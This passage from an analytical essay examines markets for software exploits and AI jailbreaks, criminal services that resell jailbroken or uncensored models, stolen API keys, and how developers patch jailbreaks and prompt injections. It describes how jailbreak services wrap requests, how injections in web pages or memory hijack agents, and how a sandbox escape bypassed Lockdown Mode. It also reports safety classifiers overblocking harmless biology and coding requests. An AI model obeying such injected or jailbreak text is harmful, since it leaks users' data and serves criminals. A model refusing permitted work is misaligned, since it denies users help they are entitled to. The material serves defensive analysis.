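The data on duplicates are also messy. In the first version of their paper, Herr and colleagues mistakenly counted as rediscoveries some Chrome reports that Google's tool had generated twice and some that one person had submitted more than once. Correcting this and similar problems lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. The data also miss some rediscoveries, because hardly anyone reports a flaw again once a patch is public.

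Neither study can measure how often two groups secretly hold the same flaw. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about the RAND results. Critics of government secrecy worry mainly about foreign spies finding the same flaws, and spies don't publish what they find.

Both sets of figures also predate AI systems that could do much of the searching. Google Cloud expected AI to speed up the discovery of vulnerabilities and the development of exploits in 2026. If many people search the same code with similar models, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and rediscovery could become considerably more common than either study found.

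### Why criminal markets don't fill up with junk

A buyer on a criminal forum can't sue a seller who delivers a worthless exploit. According to Allodi's summary, Herley and Florêncio argued in 2010 that without effective enforcement of rules, fair trade breaks down and the market may not survive.

The reasoning is similar to an economic account of the used-car market. Buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones will pay only an average price. Sellers with something good then keep it or sell it elsewhere, so average quality falls and buyers lower their offers, until mostly junk is left. Buyers also have reason to distrust a low price because, as the title of Herley and Florêncio's paper *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver* suggests, someone with a valuable attack is unlikely to sell it cheaply to strangers.

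Allodi found that a Russian forum, which he calls RuMarket, had avoided this outcome. He spent about six months building a credible identity on related hacking forums to get in. Administrators had begun enforcing a rule that applicants must have been active in the community after the Russian authorities arrested a prominent member in 2013. They also punished cheats, and most sellers used escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer has received the goods.

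Miller had wanted much the same things for the legal market in 2007. He proposed an auction site with reputations, escrow and independent checking, but a lawyer warned that running one would be legally risky, which criminals had less reason to worry about.

RuMarket's sellers could also describe an exploit without revealing the working code by citing the flaw's CVE number, its standard public identifier. A buyer could look up the number to see which program the flaw affected and what an attacker could do with it. In a sample of 19 adverts, the nine that gave CVE numbers covered 30 of the 35 exploits that Allodi could count, and received an average of 57.5 replies. Five others that described their exploits vaguely or not at all averaged 13 replies, and only one of them showed any sign of a sale.

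This works only for flaws that are already public, and the market mainly sold exploits for those. Allodi found 89 exploits for 57 flaws on the market between 2010 and 2017, sold in 38 packages costing between $100 and $8,000. Half of the newly introduced exploits appeared more than three months after the flaw became public. Buyers were paying for the work of turning a known flaw into a dependable tool.

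Prices depended on the software as well as the exploit's age. Exploits for Microsoft Office cost about $3,200 on average, compared with about $570 for Adobe Flash. By Allodi's estimates, an exploit for Java lost about 60% of its price each time its age doubled, while Microsoft exploits lost only about 5%. Only five of the 39 exploits behind these estimates were for Java, so the Java estimate is uncertain. But a rapid loss of value makes sense, because Java's makers had tightened its default security settings in 2013 and browsers had begun to block it.

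The exploits advertised on RuMarket seem to have been real. Of 78 that had been on the market for at least a year, 66 also appeared in Symantec's records of actual attacks. Exploits that attracted more discussion were more likely to appear there, while those in packages that were twice as expensive had roughly half the odds. The overlap doesn't prove that the attackers had bought their exploits on RuMarket, because other people could have written exploits for the same public flaws. Allodi could see adverts and replies, but not the sales themselves.

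Prices are lower on forums that anyone can join. Moreno-Vera, Nogueira and colleagues (2023), in *Cream Skimming the Underground*, analysed CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge collection of posts from underground forums. The hacking tools they found had a median price of $100 and a maximum of $4,400, compared with a median of $2,000 and a maximum of $8,000 in the Russian market, RuMarket. They attribute the difference to RuMarket's admission rules, which attract sellers with more mature exploits.

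Trust may explain part of the twentyfold difference in price, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because the prices were for different kinds of products and services. Some of the CrimeBB prices were for website subscriptions, and others were for repackaging an existing exploit so that antivirus software would miss it.

The open forums did not seem to consist mostly of scams either. Experts read 1,067 threads from Hackforums, the largest of the English-language forums, and classified only ten as scams. They could identify only scams that had been exposed, so the true number is probably higher. Herley and Florêncio may still be right about what cheap, open markets attract. RuMarket shows that entry checks, escrow and punishment together can keep a market going, but it doesn't show which of the three is essential.

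### From selling exploits to renting them out

An exploit kit is a web server loaded with several exploits. A customer sends victims to the server, for example from a hacked website, and the kit tries its exploits on each visitor. If one works, it installs the malicious program the customer chose. Chris Grier and colleagues described this business as "exploit-as-a-service" in a 2012 study that Allodi builds on.

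Renting solves several of Miller's problems. The code stays on the seller's server, so the customer has nothing to resell. A dissatisfied customer can stop paying after a week or a month, which limits the loss from a bad purchase. The seller also has a reason to keep the kit working, because their income depends on it. Sellers replaced old exploits, hid existing ones from antivirus software, and sometimes supplied the victims.

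The kits on RuMarket typically cost about $400 to rent for three weeks and contained seven exploits, while a package sold outright typically cost $3,000 and contained one. A customer could rent a kit for more than five months for the price of that one exploit, and wouldn't need to know how to run it. Allodi's sample included only six kits, but their prices fell over the period, while those of most other packages tended to rise.

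Allodi suggests that exploit kit operators picked the most effective exploits that others had first sold separately. One Flash exploit, for example, appeared in three standalone packages before it appeared in a kit. Kit customers could therefore benefit from the skilled work of finding and testing attacks without ever dealing with the people who did it.

In the cost model, renting replaces most of the customer's fixed cost with a regular fee. Allodi thinks lower prices may draw in would-be criminals who couldn't otherwise afford to start, leading to more attacks overall.

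### How attacks on AI compare

Attack templates are harder to use in secret than software exploits. A zero-day can run on a victim's computer without the software's vendor ever knowing, but the developer of a hosted model receives every jailbreak attempt, so each new buyer of a template makes discovery more likely. Open-weight models are more like ordinary software in this respect, because an attacker can run a private copy.

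The long exploit lifetimes in the RAND study are also a poor guide to how long AI attacks will last. They depended on vendors not knowing about the flaws. The Russian market depended on people not installing patches, but users of a hosted model don't have to install them. A new version of a model may also stop a template that nobody has reported, just as rewritten code can remove an unknown flaw. Miller lost a sale in 24 days, and if a template's life is that short, it may stop working before a seller can finish weeks of negotiation.

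Rediscovery is harder to predict. Few participants in Gray Swan's Arena came up with widely reusable templates, but the contest lasted only three weeks. Automated attackers using similar models could well find the same weaknesses, as the shared tools did in Chrome.

Templates are easier to copy than software exploits. An exploit may need changes for each new version of a program, and a buyer needs some skill to make them, while a template is text that a buyer can resell within minutes. Exclusive sales are therefore even harder to enforce, which favours renting. A seller could keep the template private and charge for a jailbroken model's answers, as an exploit kit operator charges for infections.

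Selling answers also makes a jailbreak fairly easy to check without seeing it. The buyer can send a question and judge the reply, without an in-person meeting like Miller's. The buyer must still trust that the reply came from the promised model, which was in doubt in the dispute over Pliny's claims about Fable 5. Injections are harder to check this way because the buyer wants them to work on somebody else's agent. Templates also have no equivalent of a CVE number for the buyer to look up.

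One template may work on many products and even on different developers' models, which could raise its price. But buyers of software exploits also pay for reliability. A government that wants to get into one person's phone has little use for an attack that works once in 200 attempts, while a fraudster who can try it on thousands of agents might still make money from it.

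## The criminal trade in jailbroken AI

Criminals sell access to jailbroken AI models, mostly the way exploit kit operators sold infections. The customer pays for results without receiving the attack itself. It is much less clear that anyone buys the jailbreaks themselves, and this is hard to judge because reports use "criminal AI" for products that have little in common.

### Four different goods

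*Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a survey by the security company Rapid7, lists jailbreak services, packs of prompts, open models, stolen accounts and hijacked API keys (codes that let a program send requests to a model at the account owner's expense). These fall into four types of goods, which stop working for different reasons.

| Good | What the buyer gets | What can end it |
|---|---|---|
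| Jailbreak technique | A text or method to use on the buyer's own account | The developer changes the model or its classifiers |
| Service built on a jailbroken commercial model | Answers, through the seller's website or chat bot | The developer closes the seller's accounts, or fixes the jailbreak and the seller has no other |
| Open model without safeguards | A copy of the model, or answers from the seller's copy | The seller disappears, or better models make it obsolete |
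| Stolen access to a legitimate account | Somebody else's password or API key | The owner or the developer cancels it |

Someone who buys a jailbreak technique may get an attack template, while a subscriber to a jailbroken service relies on one without receiving it. Anyone who can download an open model's weights can try to train it to stop refusing, after which it needs no jailbreak. A stolen account saves the buyer money and hides their identity, but the model still has its usual safeguards.

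Developers can fix a jailbreak, but they can't recall an open model that people have already downloaded. The count of "malicious AI tools" may therefore rise regardless of how many jailbreaks work.

### Why sellers prefer services

A seller who keeps the jailbreak secret doesn't have to compete with customers who resell it. When a customer types a request, the seller's server adds the jailbreak, sends both to the commercial model and returns only the answer. If the model's developer fixes the weakness, the seller can switch to another jailbreak, and customers may notice only a short interruption.

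But the seller has to pay the developer for every answer or find stolen keys to use. All the customers' requests also go through the seller's accounts, which the developer can close. This happened to Xanthorox, a toolkit that its sellers advertised as a custom, self-hosted AI. Google Cloud found in early 2026 that it ran on several commercial products, including Google's Gemini, and Google disabled the accounts it could identify. Xanthorox may have survived the closures, since Rapid7 was still describing it as an emerging platform in June.

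### The market in 2023

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) is the first systematic study of this trade. Its title is the researchers' word for a malicious application built on a language model. They searched nine underground marketplaces and forums with 145 keywords and collected 13,353 listings from November 2022, the month ChatGPT came out, to October 2023. Only 25 of the listings, on five of the sites, offered such applications, and together they advertised 14 services.

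Prices ranged from $5 to $199 a month, though some sellers charged a one-time fee or charged per message. Lin and colleagues point out that even the most expensive service cost half as much as a computer worm on sale for $399. This comparison makes the services look like better value than they were, because the worm was supposed to be a finished product, while a customer of an AI service still had to turn its answers into something that worked.

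The researchers obtained nine of the services, two as free samples and seven by paying. They also paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access. Another seller grew suspicious of their questions and refused to deal with them.

The researchers tested the nine services with 31 requests for malicious code, phishing emails and fake websites, making each request three times. Two services, DarkGPT and EscapeGPT, did well at writing malicious code that compiled and evaded antivirus scanners. WolfGPT wrote readable phishing emails that got past a spam filter. Most services did poorly at fake websites. The requests came from the sellers' own advertisements, so the services could be expected to handle them fairly well. The underlying models that the researchers could identify were GPT-3.5 or older, so their abilities are weak evidence of what a service could do now.

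WormGPT was the best known of the 14. Lin and colleagues traced 84 payments made to its cryptocurrency addresses between July and September 2023, worth $28,325 in total. The payments are good evidence of demand but poor evidence that the product worked, because the researchers also paid and received nothing, and other customers complained of the same thing.

By March 2024, only four of the nine services were still accessible. Three had stopped working because OpenAI retired the old models they ran on, and two because their websites had closed. Lin and colleagues don't attribute any of the five closures to a jailbreak being fixed. All three services they had classified as relying on jailbreak prompts were still accessible, though a service can stay online after its jailbreak has stopped working.

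Much of what these sellers charged for was available free. Lin and colleagues also found 198 malicious applications on two public sites where people share AI tools they have made. For 143 of them, anyone could read the jailbreak on the application's page. These pages contained 127 different jailbreaks, so few of the makers had copied one another word for word, and buyers in this market don't seem to all be paying for the same few templates.

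### Trim's scanner

*How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026), a report for the security company Cato Networks, follows a Russian-speaking criminal called Trim. In March 2026, Trim posted a free guide to jailbreaking Claude Opus on a cybercrime forum, saying it was meant to earn the members' trust. In June, Trim returned with a product, an automated scanner for weaknesses in websites. The scanner used Claude Opus 4.8 for the most serious findings and an open model, GLM-5, to write reports.

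The guide worked as an advertisement, much as a free public jailbreak can build a reputation. But Maor reports no price for the scanner and no sale. Trim offered the first 50 testers free access and asked for partners to help make money from it. In a news article about Maor's findings, *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, Mascellino (2026) nevertheless writes that Trim had moved on to selling a commercial platform.

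Maor also doesn't describe a test of the scanner. The scanner contains 14 conventional scanning tools as well as the two models, so even a successful scan wouldn't show that the jailbreak had contributed much. Claude might have done some of the same work without a jailbreak, since legitimate security testers scan websites too. Another forum member said that Trim's methods worked, which is more support than most such claims receive, but a stranger's word on a criminal forum is weak evidence.

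### Kriminal

There is better evidence about Kriminal, a website that sells supposedly unrestricted AI. ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, a security vendor's report, found that the site's code lists xAI's Grok as the main model for all conversations and other suppliers' models for specialised jobs. Kriminal's operators nevertheless tell customers that it is not a jailbreak on top of someone else's model. The site has a free tier and four paid ones, from $12.99 a month for about 200 messages to $99 for about 1,800.

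ThreatDown also asked Kriminal for the instructions it adds to each request to make the model ignore its restrictions, and the service revealed them. Lin and colleagues had already worked out 52 jailbreaks that applications were trying to hide. A service can therefore hide its technique only from customers who make little effort to get it, which weakens one of the main reasons for selling a service.

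The code shows that Kriminal was set up to buy answers from xAI and resell them, but not how often the added instructions make Grok answer requests it would otherwise refuse. ThreatDown doesn't report sending the same requests directly to Grok for comparison.

Kriminal's business also looks small by its own account. Its home page claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages sent, or about eight messages per user. At its standard price of ten cents a message, those messages would be worth $1,840. The site was new, and that total leaves out services it sells separately, such as files of information about a person. The figures may also be invented, but a seller who invents figures would normally exaggerate them.

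ThreatDown considers the service resilient because each of its dozen or so suppliers sees only part of the operation, but this seems overstated. If xAI closed Kriminal's account, the site would lose its main model whatever the other suppliers did. Kriminal could then open a new account or buy a stolen key, which would be harder for xAI to deal with.

### Luciferus

In August 2026, the security company Sophos found a service called Luciferus on a hacking forum. The seller promoted it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude (Markovic, 2026, *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*). The forum advertisement listed prices of $35, $55 and $75 a month, while the service's website listed $22, $34.75 and $47.14 for what appear to be the same three levels. Sophos could not explain the difference.

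The seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters. Sophos could not confirm this and thought, with low confidence, that Luciferus ran on Qwen, an open model family from Alibaba. Sophos tested the cheapest tier with one request for a simple piece of malware and received source code. It did not run the code, so the test does not show whether the malware works.

Luciferus appeals to sellers because it has no jailbreak for a developer to fix. The model runs on equipment the seller owns or rents, so no AI developer can see the requests or close the account. An earlier service, described in the Malla study, pointed to an open Llama model without safeguards. The seller has to pay for computing instead, and customers get only what an open model can do.

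### Resold accounts and keys

Google Cloud describes a thriving black market in hijacked API keys, which thieves collect from insecure open-source AI tools. Sophos' *AI in the underground* also found sellers offering keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The only price on record comes from Trim, whose guide pointed readers to a reseller selling Claude keys for $4.

Nobody reports how much use a $4 key allows or how long it lasts. The key also might not have been stolen. In May 2026, Google Cloud described groups that automatically register premium accounts and exploit free trials. Other groups pool many accounts behind a single gateway, which could also be used to resell access. Someone who buys a key from such a gateway may be sharing it with strangers.

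*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes criminals who stole AI keys from companies they broke into. Anthropic suspects they belong to the ShinyHunters extortion group. The criminals used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, while the company they stole it from was charged for the usage.

A criminal using someone else's API key avoids the model fees for each attempt, but still has to pay for a new key when the developer cancels the old one. Rapid7 reports that criminals at the cheap end of the market often still default to free tools and stolen access. Many criminals apparently care more about how good a model is than whether it is jailbroken.

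### Ordinary models sold as hacker AI

The strongest evidence that this trade is smaller than it looks comes from Russia, where the security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University published a study of AI and cybersecurity in December 2026 that included offers on criminal sites. Antipov (2026), in *Хакеры тоже попались на развод*, reports that sellers charged $60 to $700 for access to general-purpose models passed off as specialised hacking AI.

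The researchers examined the leaked source code of one such service. The service used an open model from the French company Mistral, which composed its answers from publicly available articles on cybersecurity. The seller had instructed the model to pretend to be an AI without restrictions. Two advertised functions, automatically scanning networks and generating viruses that change their own code, did not exist.

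More than 4,000 people had registered with the service, but only about 200, or roughly one in 20, had paid. Kriminal's count of 2,300 "active users" may also overstate its paying customers, since Kriminal has a free tier too.

An ordinary subscription to an AI service costs $20 to $50 a month, according to CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026). The comparison is rough because the reports omit how long the $60 to $700 access lasted, but it suggests that some criminals pay more for a worse model than they could get legally.

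A buyer can't easily detect this fraud by trying the product, because most open models will answer simple questions about hacking and a beginner may not know what a better answer would look like. Three sellers in the Malla study delivered nothing at all, which customers could recognise, so selling a disguised model is safer for a cheat. The Russian market for software exploits relied on entry checks and escrow to deal with cheats.

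One leaked service can't show how many of the others are fake, especially since sellers who protect their source code badly may also sell bad products. The Malla researchers received working services for most of their payments, and Sophos obtained malware code from Luciferus. Rapid7 seems about right that some services are useful, others are public models sold at inflated prices, and many don't last long.

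By contrast, analysts at Kaspersky, another Russian company, say that active sales of AI tools on the dark web began in 2026, according to CNews' *Распространение вредоносных ИИ-инструментов и трансформация методов хактивистов* (2026). Both companies could be right, because a tool can sell well without doing what its seller promises.

Nearly everyone who investigates this market has something to sell. Security vendors benefit when the threat looks large, and ThreatDown ends its report with an advertisement in which it tells readers they have six months to prepare. The finding about disguised models is more credible because it goes against the interests of the company that reported it. AI developers have the opposite bias, since they want their safeguards to look effective. Google Cloud says attackers have not achieved a breakthrough against the core security of the leading models. Anthropic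 says it found no use of its Fable or Mythos models in its misuse cases, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities. Outsiders can't check either statement. Prices, site code and payment records are more useful evidence than anyone's description of the threat.

### Signs of a market in templates

A real market in jailbreak templates would leave traces that a market in services does not.

Repeat sales would be the simplest sign that a jailbreak technique works, whether a seller sells it to several customers or a customer returns to buy the next one. If these techniques work, prices should also fall after a developer fixes a weakness, and some buyers should pay more for exclusive rights, as they do for software exploits.

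Neither Rapid7 nor Sophos, which both surveyed the underground trade in 2026, reports any of these for templates. The nearest thing is an offer that the security company ZeroFox found in June 2026. Someone in a chat group claimed to have jailbreaks for nearly all major models, including Claude Opus 4.8, but named no prices. The post shows that somebody thought jailbreaks were worth advertising, but not that anybody paid for one. (ZeroFox found no similar offers for Claude Fable 5. The post appeared a day before that model's release, so its absence from the list means nothing.)

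Some evidence suggests that these services get repeat business. Four services in the Malla study kept receiving good reviews, and WormGPT took dozens of payments. Sellers also compete on price, and one advertised EscapeGPT as cheaper and better than WormGPT. But no one has linked a price cut to a fix.

WormGPT 4, one of several later products to use the WormGPT name, cost $50 a month or $220 for life, according to TechRadar's *Malicious LLMs are letting even unskilled hackers to craft dangerous new malware*. A lifetime licence therefore cost less than five months' subscription. A seller might set such a price if they doubted that the service, or the customer's interest, would last much longer than that.

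Criminals do seem to buy skill. Since January 2026, Sophos has seen more advertisements from people who want to hire or work with AI specialists, including prompt engineers. Members of the same forums share prompt templates freely. Seeking specialists makes sense if fixes are frequent, because someone who understands why a template worked can write another when a fix breaks it.

Jailbreaks could still be sold privately. Brokers buy software exploits quietly, and a government that wanted an exclusive jailbreak would be unlikely to advertise for one in a chat group. Most reports on criminal AI also rely on sources that are much easier to access than the Russian exploit market was. The lack of evidence for a private market is therefore only moderately strong evidence that none exists, though it fits the economics of a product that is so easy to copy.

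All of these offers concern jailbreaks. Neither Rapid7 nor Sophos mentions anyone selling prompt injection templates, although injection is the more direct way to make money from somebody else's agent.

### Whether open models reduce the demand for jailbreaks

If a criminal can use a model without safeguards, a jailbreak for a commercial model is worth only what the commercial model can do better. For many tasks, the difference is close to nothing. An open model can write a convincing phishing email, and KawaiiGPT, a free rival to WormGPT 4, can also write phishing messages. Cisco Talos, a security research group, watched one attacker give up on a model that refused a task and switch to an uncensored one, which completed it.

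Running a large open model still costs money. Trim's guide put the rent for a suitable server at $3 an hour, so a month of Luciferus at $35 costs about as much as 12 hours of rental. A subscription makes sense for someone who needs a few answers a week or can't set up a server, and that kind of customer doesn't need a jailbreak.

The remaining demand should be for work that open models can't yet do well. Positive Technologies and ITMO estimate that open models match closed ones on cybersecurity tasks after 5 to 13 months. Trim's scanner fits this pattern, since it used an open model for routine report-writing and kept Claude for the most serious weaknesses. ReliaQuest, another security company, finds that criminals mainly choose between leading commercial models and open ones, and use purpose-built "dark" models less often than before.

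The same lag limits how long a jailbreak stays valuable, even if the developer never fixes it. A criminal who pays for a way to get a certain kind of help from a closed model may be able to get equally good help from an open one within about a year. A jailbreak that kept working on each new closed model would escape this limit and be worth much more than anything these sellers have priced.

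## How AI developers fix an attack, and how long it stays useful

An attack is useful from its discovery until fixes make it worthless, so how long it lasts depends on what developers do and how soon they do it. Patching ordinary software usually means correcting the faulty code, but patching an AI model can mean anything from blocking one piece of text to retraining the whole model.

### Four kinds of fix

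| Fix | What it stops | How quickly it can ship | What it costs users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking known wording | Copies of the attack | Fastest, since only a configuration changes | Little |
| Training a classifier on a family of attacks | The same technique in new words | Under three weeks in one case, several weeks in another | Some harmless requests blocked |
| Retraining the model | Similar attacks, including some that nobody has reported | No published times | Possible changes in other behaviour |
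| Limiting what the agent may do | Some of the harm, but not the attack itself | Fast if the limit is already a setting | Lost features and extra confirmations |

A developer can block known wording by writing a pattern that matches the reported text and automatically checking incoming material for it. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes such patterns as "point fixes" that Google can ship faster than it can retrain a model. They work well against people who paste a template without understanding it, but badly against anyone who can rephrase it. Light rewording revived many of the old jailbreaks in the JailbreakHub collection.

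A classifier can recognise a technique even when the wording is new. The developer trains it on many examples of the technique alongside harmless messages, then chooses how suspicious a message must look before the classifier blocks it. A stricter setting blocks more attacks, but it also blocks more harmless messages from users.

Developers can fix an attack by retraining the model it targets. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company did this for the agent in Atlas, its web browser. OpenAI trained a second model to write prompt injections. This model could test a draft in a simulator and revise it based on how the agent reasoned and acted. OpenAI then trained the agent against the injections that worked, and released the retrained model to all Atlas users in December 2025. Such training may also protect against unreported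 attacks if the agent learns to generally ignore instructions in web pages. But OpenAI published no success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

The last kind of fix limits the damage when an attack succeeds. Google's versions include asking the user to confirm an action, cleaning up suspicious web addresses and restricting which tools an agent may use in sequence. OpenAI's most drastic version is Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting. It came out for enterprise customers in February 2026 and for personal accounts in June, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). It restricts browsing to saved copies of web pages and turns off agent mode and other features, so that a hijacked model has fewer ways to send private data to an attacker.

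OpenAI warns on its help page that an injection in a saved page or an uploaded file can still distort ChatGPT's answers in Lockdown Mode. Willison (2026) still thinks the approach is sound because the limits are fixed rules, whereas an attacker might persuade an AI system to make an exception if the defence relied on its judgement. The drawback is that Lockdown Mode removes features many people use ChatGPT for, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, said it was "not meant for everyone".

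### What a complete fix looks like

Lockdown Mode had an ordinary software flaw. In February 2026, ChatGPT gained a preview that displays web pages written in a conversation. The preview runs them in a sandbox, a sealed-off area meant to keep their code away from the rest of the app. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) reports that the security company Check Point found pop-up windows could escape both the sandbox and the limits of Lockdown Mode. In one of ChatGPT's desktop apps, a malicious customised version of ChatGPT could have used this to steal the whole conversation without the user clicking anything.

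OpenAI fixed the flaw by September 18, 2026. It removed two permissions, one that let the preview open pop-ups and one that let those pop-ups leave the sandbox, according to *Check Point Bypassed ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode With a Popup* (Duggan, 2026). Check Point retried the technique, found that it no longer worked, and published its findings on November 5. TechRadar reports that OpenAI made the change on its own servers, so users had nothing to install.

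Removing a permission blocks that route whatever the attacker writes, because the software that enforces permissions doesn't interpret language. OpenAI didn't have to decide how suspicious a pop-up should look before blocking it, so there was no trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. The four fixes for models don't offer this protection, except when a limit on the agent is a fixed rule. Even then, the limit can fail if the code that enforces it is flawed, as the Lockdown Mode case shows.

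Even a complete fix covers only one flaw. About a week before Check Point published, the company Parameter Labs described a different flaw in the same preview, which could let an attacker take over the account of someone who opened a shared conversation. Repairing these two flaws did not make the model harder to mislead.

### Blocking a family of attacks from one example

Researchers have often broken new defences for language models within hours of their release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, therefore proposed that developers stop aiming for a model that resists everything. They should watch for new jailbreaks and block the whole family as soon as one example turns up. The most effective of the five methods they tested has four steps:

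1. The developer notices a successful jailbreak, for example by reviewing the model's answers afterwards.
2. A language model summarises how the jailbreak works and writes imitations of it for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 for each type of jailbreak.
3. The developer trains a classifier on the imitations, together with harmless messages.
4. The developer adjusts the classifier's threshold so that it refuses about as many harmless messages as before.

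Peng and colleagues tested this with six types of jailbreak on three models. Each attempt applied one type to one of 100 harmful requests, and a separate model judged whether the answer was harmful. After the classifier learned from a single example of each type, new attacks of the same types succeeded 99.6% less often. Altered versions, such as the same trick with a different code or an extra instruction, succeeded 93.6% less often.

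When the researchers trained the classifier on the single examples alone, attacks of both sorts succeeded 12% of the time on average, compared with 1.3% when it had all the imitations. A method that blocked matching text patterns also did well against attacks of the same type, but lost much more of its effect than the classifier did against the altered versions.

A reduction of 93.6% would make attacks unprofitable for many attackers who need volume. In the earlier invented example, it would cut a template's success rate from 0.5% to about 0.03%, far below the break-even rate of 0.2%. It would be much less reassuring against someone who needs only one dangerous answer. Peng and colleagues write that rapid response suits attacks that do their damage through repeated use, but may be inadequate where one output can cause great harm.

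The test was also easier for the defence than real attacks would be. The researchers chose the altered versions in advance, so nobody studied the new classifier to find a way past it. The harmless messages came from ordinary ChatGPT conversations that had already been filtered for inappropriate content, which probably left few borderline requests. The classifier had trained on messages from the same collection, and Peng and colleagues think this partly explains why it refused so few harmless messages.

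Developers now describe much the same process for their own products. At Google, according to Gavish, staff reproduce each new injection, check whether it duplicates a known one and add it to a catalogue. A system called Simula then generates variants of the catalogued attacks. Google uses some of the variants to retrain its defences and the rest to test them. OpenAI describes a similar "rapid response loop" for Atlas, but its own automated attacker supplies most of the new attacks, so the company doesn't have to wait for someone to use them.

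Outside testers can also help developers fix attacks. From May to August 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI strengthened them between rounds, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. In response to some of them, OpenAI changed the product, changed how it enforced its policies, or trained its classifiers further.

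By the end of the testing, finding a jailbreak that worked across many harmful requests took sophisticated techniques and set off a large number of warnings. A real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing, but OpenAI had turned off account bans for the testers and let them read the reasoning of its monitoring models. The safeguards had made jailbreaks harder to find as well as harder to use.

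More examples don't fix every weakness, though. The British and American institutes tested several versions of Anthropic's classifiers, and the results led to changes to the system's architecture as well as targeted improvements to its filters, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

### The safety margin and the June 2026 classifier

Anthropic tries to make some jailbreaks harmless before anybody finds them. Its classifiers for Claude Fable 5 deliberately block many requests that resemble dangerous ones but are probably innocent. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this band of requests a "safety margin". A jailbreak that gets past the classifiers may work only on requests within this margin, and not on dangerous ones.

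The first well-documented breach came within days of Fable 5's release on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The finding prompted US export controls, which led Anthropic to suspend access to the model on June 12. Anthropic then trained a new classifier to target the reported behaviour. On June 30, it announced that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, and it restored access the next day.

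Anthropic considers the breach minor because, in its tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. These tests are fairly persuasive, although Anthropic ran them itself and had a strong interest in getting its model back on sale. Anthropic also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

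The 99% figure is harder to interpret, because Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it made or how much it varied the wording. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that what gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, and 99 blocked attempts should attract attention. But a classifier trained on one technique ought to do well against that technique, so the figure is little evidence of how well it would block the next one.

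Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. A flagged request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. Some programmers may therefore have received much the same help from a weaker model, while the classifier blocked access to Fable's greater abilities.

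Less than three months later, Anthropic reversed part of this. Its next version, Fable 5.1, is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but still not to write exploits for them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* estimates that the cybersecurity safeguards will intervene about 60% less often per session for users of its coding tool. Some of that drop comes from allowing requests that the old classifier blocked, not from better accuracy. Most of what the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to do would no longer require a jailbreak.

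### The case for faster fixes, and against

A faster fix gives the finder of an attack less time to recover its cost and gives copiers less time to use it. Speed is especially important when a template is public, because the number of people who can use it may grow every day. A developer that has a fix ready for a hosted model also gains little by delaying its release.

The most common objection is that developers in a hurry block too much. Fable 5's biology safeguards are the clearest example. Anthropic deliberately launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because a single serious failure could be catastrophic and a precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In June 2026, a little-known tester called seconds0 gave the model 120 harmless multiple-choice exam questions. The classifier blocked 43 of them, including all 15 in high-school biology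 but only 11 of the 15 in virology, which makes little sense for a filter against biological weapons. It blocked none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The test was small and concentrated on subjects likely to trigger the classifier, so the overall rate of 36% doesn't apply to ordinary use.

Loosening the biology filter took longer than tightening the cybersecurity one. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules for what the biology classifier should block, consulting experts, producing new training data, retraining and testing. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the result on August 7, almost two months after the launch. In the company's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to a weaker model. A similar delay is likely whenever a developer blocks too much at first and corrects it later, because it has to check that permitting each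 new topic doesn't also permit something dangerous.

A rushed fix can also cause a regression, meaning that it breaks something that used to work. GPT-3.5's refusal to do simple sums inside known jailbreaks was a mild example, because few legitimate users put sums inside jailbreaks. It would matter much more if an email agent started ignoring legitimate instructions. Google runs simulated attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs with each new defence on and then off, which measures how much protection the defence adds. To find regressions, developers need to test the agent on ordinary tasks with no attacker.

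Some fixes fail to stop the next variant of an attack. In September 2025, Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Fixed ChatGPT Security Flaw That Put Gmail Data at Risk* (2025) reported that OpenAI had patched a flaw that the security company Radware found in Deep Research, an agent that can read a user's Gmail while preparing a report. Radware's researchers then got past ChatGPT's new protections with another attack, which could also plant instructions in the assistant's long-term memory, according to eWeek's *A 'Zombie' AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*. The OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026) dates OpenAI's second fix to December 2025. Radware found the second attack before then, so the first fix held for less than three months against people as skilled as its researchers, though it may have held longer against less skilled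 attackers.

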